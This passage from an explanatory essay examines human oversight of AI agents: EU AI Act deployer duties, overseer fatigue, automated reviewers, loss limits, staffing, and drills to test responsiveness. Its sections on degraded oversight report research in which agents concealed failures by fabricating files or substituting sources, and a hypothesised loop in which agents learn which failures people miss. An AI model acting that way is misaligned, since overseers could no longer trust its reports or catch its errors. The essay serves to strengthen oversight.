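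Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and follow the provider's instructions, but can decide how to organise their own staff. Article 26 doesn't expressly require anyone to be reachable either. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says teams often offer an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight. Such a chart shows who is responsible, but not whether that person can be reached outside working hours.

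Gardhouse and colleagues go further and argue that deployers don't have to implement the oversight measures that a provider specifies. In their view, the general duty to follow instructions doesn't clearly cover complex oversight arrangements, and the duty to monitor only requires deployers to observe passively and suspend use when risks arise. The legal text also supports a stricter reading. It leaves deployers free to organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which seems to assume that deployers will implement those measures. If so, a provider could create a duty to be reachable by writing "a trained person must be able to respond within ten minutes" into its instructions.

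The closest thing to a guarantee of notice is the deployer's duty to report. Deployers must suspend a system and tell the provider and the authorities "without undue delay" if they have reason to think it presents a risk. They must report a serious incident immediately once they identify it. But a deployer can't identify an incident from an alarm nobody has read, so an unreachable overseer also delays the report.

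Neither article applies yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and the Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

Technical standards could make the duties more specific before then. Under the Act, systems that follow the EU's harmonised standards are presumed to comply with its requirements, but most of these standards are unfinished, which is one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. A draft standard on human oversight was open for public comment until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a notice from the German standards body. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes this draft as primarily for organisations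 that put AI systems on the market or into service. The deployer, however, will usually decide whether anyone is on call.

### What an overseer needs besides a working phone

A legal duty to be reachable would secure only some of the conditions an overseer needs. Gaube and colleagues list three preconditions for monitoring and two for intervening. The table applies all five to the developer on the plane and to the same developer at a desk after approving 50 requests in a row.

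| Precondition | On the plane | At the desk after 50 approvals |
|---|---|---|
| The right information is available | No, because the phone is offline | Yes, it is on the screen |
| The overseer detects the relevant signs | No | Less reliably than at the start |
| The overseer interprets them correctly | No | Doubtful, if the request looks like the previous 50 |
| The overseer is capable of acting | Has the authority and skill, but doesn't know there is a problem | Has the authority and skill, but may not grasp the situation |
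| An intervention is available and workable | No | Yes, with one click |

The framework doesn't list reachability separately, but reachability affects it mainly through the requirements that information is timely and that an intervention is workable in the circumstances. An auditor could easily discover that the developer had been on a plane. The conditions that still held during the flight were the ones an auditor can check from records, such as that the request appeared and that the developer had permission to refuse it. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can become symbolic in this way.

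### How overseeing agents degrades the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that using agents makes people worse at overseeing them. The paper builds on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises the task and follows the situation, so the operator is less prepared to step in when the machine needs help.

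Some of this happens within a single session, through alert fatigue and a reliance on quick judgements. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other effects take months or years, and rest won't reverse them, though it may restore concentration. For example, a developer who lets agents write every database migration gradually loses the skill needed to spot a bad one.

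Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired overseers tend to approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim. If a company treats each approval as evidence that its agent did well and trains the next version on those approvals, that version will produce more such plans, and overseers will examine them even less carefully.

Training could also teach an agent which failures people rarely notice. In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, agents concealed failures by replacing sources they couldn't reach or fabricating files. This undermines the guarantee that an overseer will be notified, even if the overseer answers every message, because the agent never reports the failure. A company therefore needs to detect problems without relying on the agent's account, such as by comparing the agent's summaries with the raw record of its actions.

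The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others. Anthropic's testers caught fewer planted commands late in a session, which fits the claim about tiredness. The evidence of long-term harm comes mostly from other uses of AI. For example, Mitchell and colleagues cite initial findings of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but those findings are poor evidence of whether an engineer would notice a dangerous command. The feedback loop is a plausible hypothesis that the paper doesn't test.

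### Objections to this argument

People may adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, often partway through a long plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. These objections show that overseeing agents is harder, but not that people can't learn to do it. Anthropic's data on Claude Code suggest some adaptation, since experienced users approved fewer individual actions and interrupted more often. But this doesn't help when the overseer can't be reached, for example on a plane.

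Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations, reasoning records and audit logs will solve the problem, and several of their own proposals are tools of this kind. But an explanation helps only someone with the energy and knowledge to examine it, and a wrong explanation can make a bad action look sensible. Better tools also can't shorten a nine-hour shift or give an unqualified reviewer the right expertise. This argument seems right, and it applies to reachability too, because better tools can't make up for an absent overseer.

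The broadest objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as agents become better aligned, meaning more reliable at doing what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this, that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now, and that any agent flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail some of them. They add that training on human preferences can't be trusted to fix the problem if those preferences come from tired people who like confident answers.

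The last point is the strongest, and it means that a high approval rate can't establish that an agent is safe to leave alone. Agents might still become safe enough for most work, and a more reliable agent would need rescuing less often. But its overseers would then have less practice at rescuing it.

### Automated reviewers

A company can depend less on people by having software review the agent's actions. The software can work while people are asleep or travelling, and it can stop a script within seconds. It may also be more accurate than the people it replaces, as auto mode's classifier was in Anthropic's tester study. Mitchell and colleagues support automating checks that require no judgement, such as confirming that a backup exists before the agent deletes a table. But deciding whether the company still needs last year's invoices does require judgement, and the answer may not be written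 down anywhere that software can read.

People still have to decide what the reviewer should block and find out what it misses, but they can do much of this work later. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight from systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns over days or weeks and change the system to prevent future harm. Someone responsible for systemic oversight can be unreachable during a five-hour flight without weakening it.

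The misses are hard to find by looking through the record, though. Suppose the agents take 10,000 actions a week, ten of them dangerous, and the reviewer catches 89 per cent of those. About one dangerous action a week gets through. A person who examines a random 5 per cent of the actions the reviewer allowed will come across a miss only about once every 18 weeks, and may not recognise it.

### Limits set in advance

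A company can also set rules beforehand for how much an agent may do without a person. Mitchell and colleagues call these bounded autonomy specifications. Gaube and colleagues suggest that real-time oversight may be infeasible for complex systems of interacting agents, and that developers might need to build in guardrails before deployment.

The form of the limit determines whether it survives a long absence. Suppose an agent may change at most 500 customer records an hour, and each mistake costs $2 to repair. The greatest possible loss is

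$$L_{\max} = q \times T \times k$$

where $q$ is the hourly limit, $T$ is the number of hours until somebody intervenes, and $k$ is the cost of each mistake. For the five-hour flight, this comes to 500 × 5 × $2 = $5,000, and for a weekend of 60 hours it comes to $60,000. A total limit of 500 changes until a person has checked them would cap the loss at $1,000, however long the overseer was away. With 40 agents, the company would also need a limit on all of them together, or the cap would really be $40,000.

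A limit on quantity, such as a cap of 500 changes, has an advantage over an emergency shutdown triggered by particular events because it works even if nobody foresaw the bug. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that designers of such a shutdown have to anticipate the triggering events, which is difficult when agents work in unfamiliar situations. Undoing the agent's work afterwards requires a safe earlier state to return to, and an irreversible action may leave none.

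Some harm doesn't depend on how much an agent does, since a single email can reveal every customer's address. People have to choose limits that reflect such risks, decide when to make exceptions, and resist raising the limits each time one delays a harmless job.

### Staffed oversight with protected attention

To promise that a person will stop harm or learn of it in time, a company must employ people to be available. A week has 168 hours, so one post needs 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five once holidays, illness and training take up 15 per cent of their time. At $90 an hour, covering the post costs about $15,000 a week. Divided among 40 agents, that is less than $400 each, which may be reasonable for agents that handle payments but far too much for agents that format reports. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the cost of oversight can defeat the purpose of using autonomous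 agents.

These people also need conditions that let them pay attention. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shifts for risky or long-running tasks, and rotation between work with and without AI. Staff should regularly do the underlying task themselves, so they can still judge whether an agent has done it well. Employers should drop targets that reward fast approval. The approver also shouldn't benefit from the approval, so a developer rushing to meet a Friday deadline shouldn't be the only person deciding whether to delete a table. The drawback of this rule is that the developer probably knows the most about the table.

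Adding overseers can create new gaps. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that it would be unclear which of its two designated overseers was responsible. An alarm that rings on two phones can go unanswered because each person assumes the other will answer, so each shift needs one named person who answers first.

Quiet shifts are also a problem because people are bad at watching for long periods when little happens. Staff could spend this time on systemic oversight, such as investigating the automated reviewer's decisions, as long as urgent requests can interrupt them. They would still have to make the hardest decisions, often about work they hadn't followed. Staffing therefore works best with a limit on the damage that can occur while the person on duty reads the request.

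### Testing the promises

A company can test whether its software blocks unapproved actions by running the agent on a copy of its database with nobody available to approve anything. The agent should try every action that requires approval, both directly and from inside a script, and try again after a restart. The testers should let each approval request time out. If even one deletion goes through, the company can't guarantee that deletions require approval, even if the software blocked the other 999 attempts.

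Checking whether people approve carefully requires a different test. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, or "canaries", among the items an overseer reviews, much as Anthropic did with its testers. If an overseer misses one, the company can give them a break, a different task or more training.

A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of an overseer's detection rate. An overseer who catches 16 out of 20 has an observed rate of 80 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 92 per cent. The planted errors also have to resemble the agent's real mistakes. Most people would question a request to delete every file on the server, but far fewer would notice that a routine command names the wrong database.

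Mitchell and colleagues propose planting tasks for the agent as well. For example, a tester can delete a file and then ask the agent to summarise it. The agent passes if it reports that the file is missing, but if it produces a summary, its overseer can't rely on it to report failures.

Drills test the rescue and notice promises. The company sends a realistic alarm at a random time and measures how long the person takes to acknowledge it and to stop a harmless practice process. The drills should include nights, weekends and holidays, and they should be unannounced because people who expect a drill keep their phones beside them.

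Even a perfect record proves less than it seems to. If the true chance of failure is $p$ and the drills are independent, the chance of passing all $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A company that passes a drill every week for a year could still have a failure rate of almost 6 per cent. It would need about 300 drills without a failure to support a claim that someone responds in time on 99 per cent of occasions.

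The company should report the slowest responses as well as the average. Here are invented results from 50 drills with a time window of 15 minutes:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average response time, leaving out unanswered drills | 9.9 minutes |
| Answered within 15 minutes | 44 of 50 (88%) |
| Answered within 15 minutes at night | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| Slowest answer | 3 hours |
| Never answered | 3 |

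The average response time is well within the window, partly because unanswered alarms have no response time to include. All six failures happened at night, so this company could reasonably promise a quick response during the day but not overnight. If its agents work overnight, it needs a night shift or stricter limits after hours.

Testing people has drawbacks. A night drill wakes someone when nothing is wrong, so the company should let them start late the next day. Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers may reuse the results to judge performance. Staff who fear being recorded as the slowest to respond may also learn to tap "acknowledge" before they are properly awake, so a drill should ask for a simple decision that they can get wrong.
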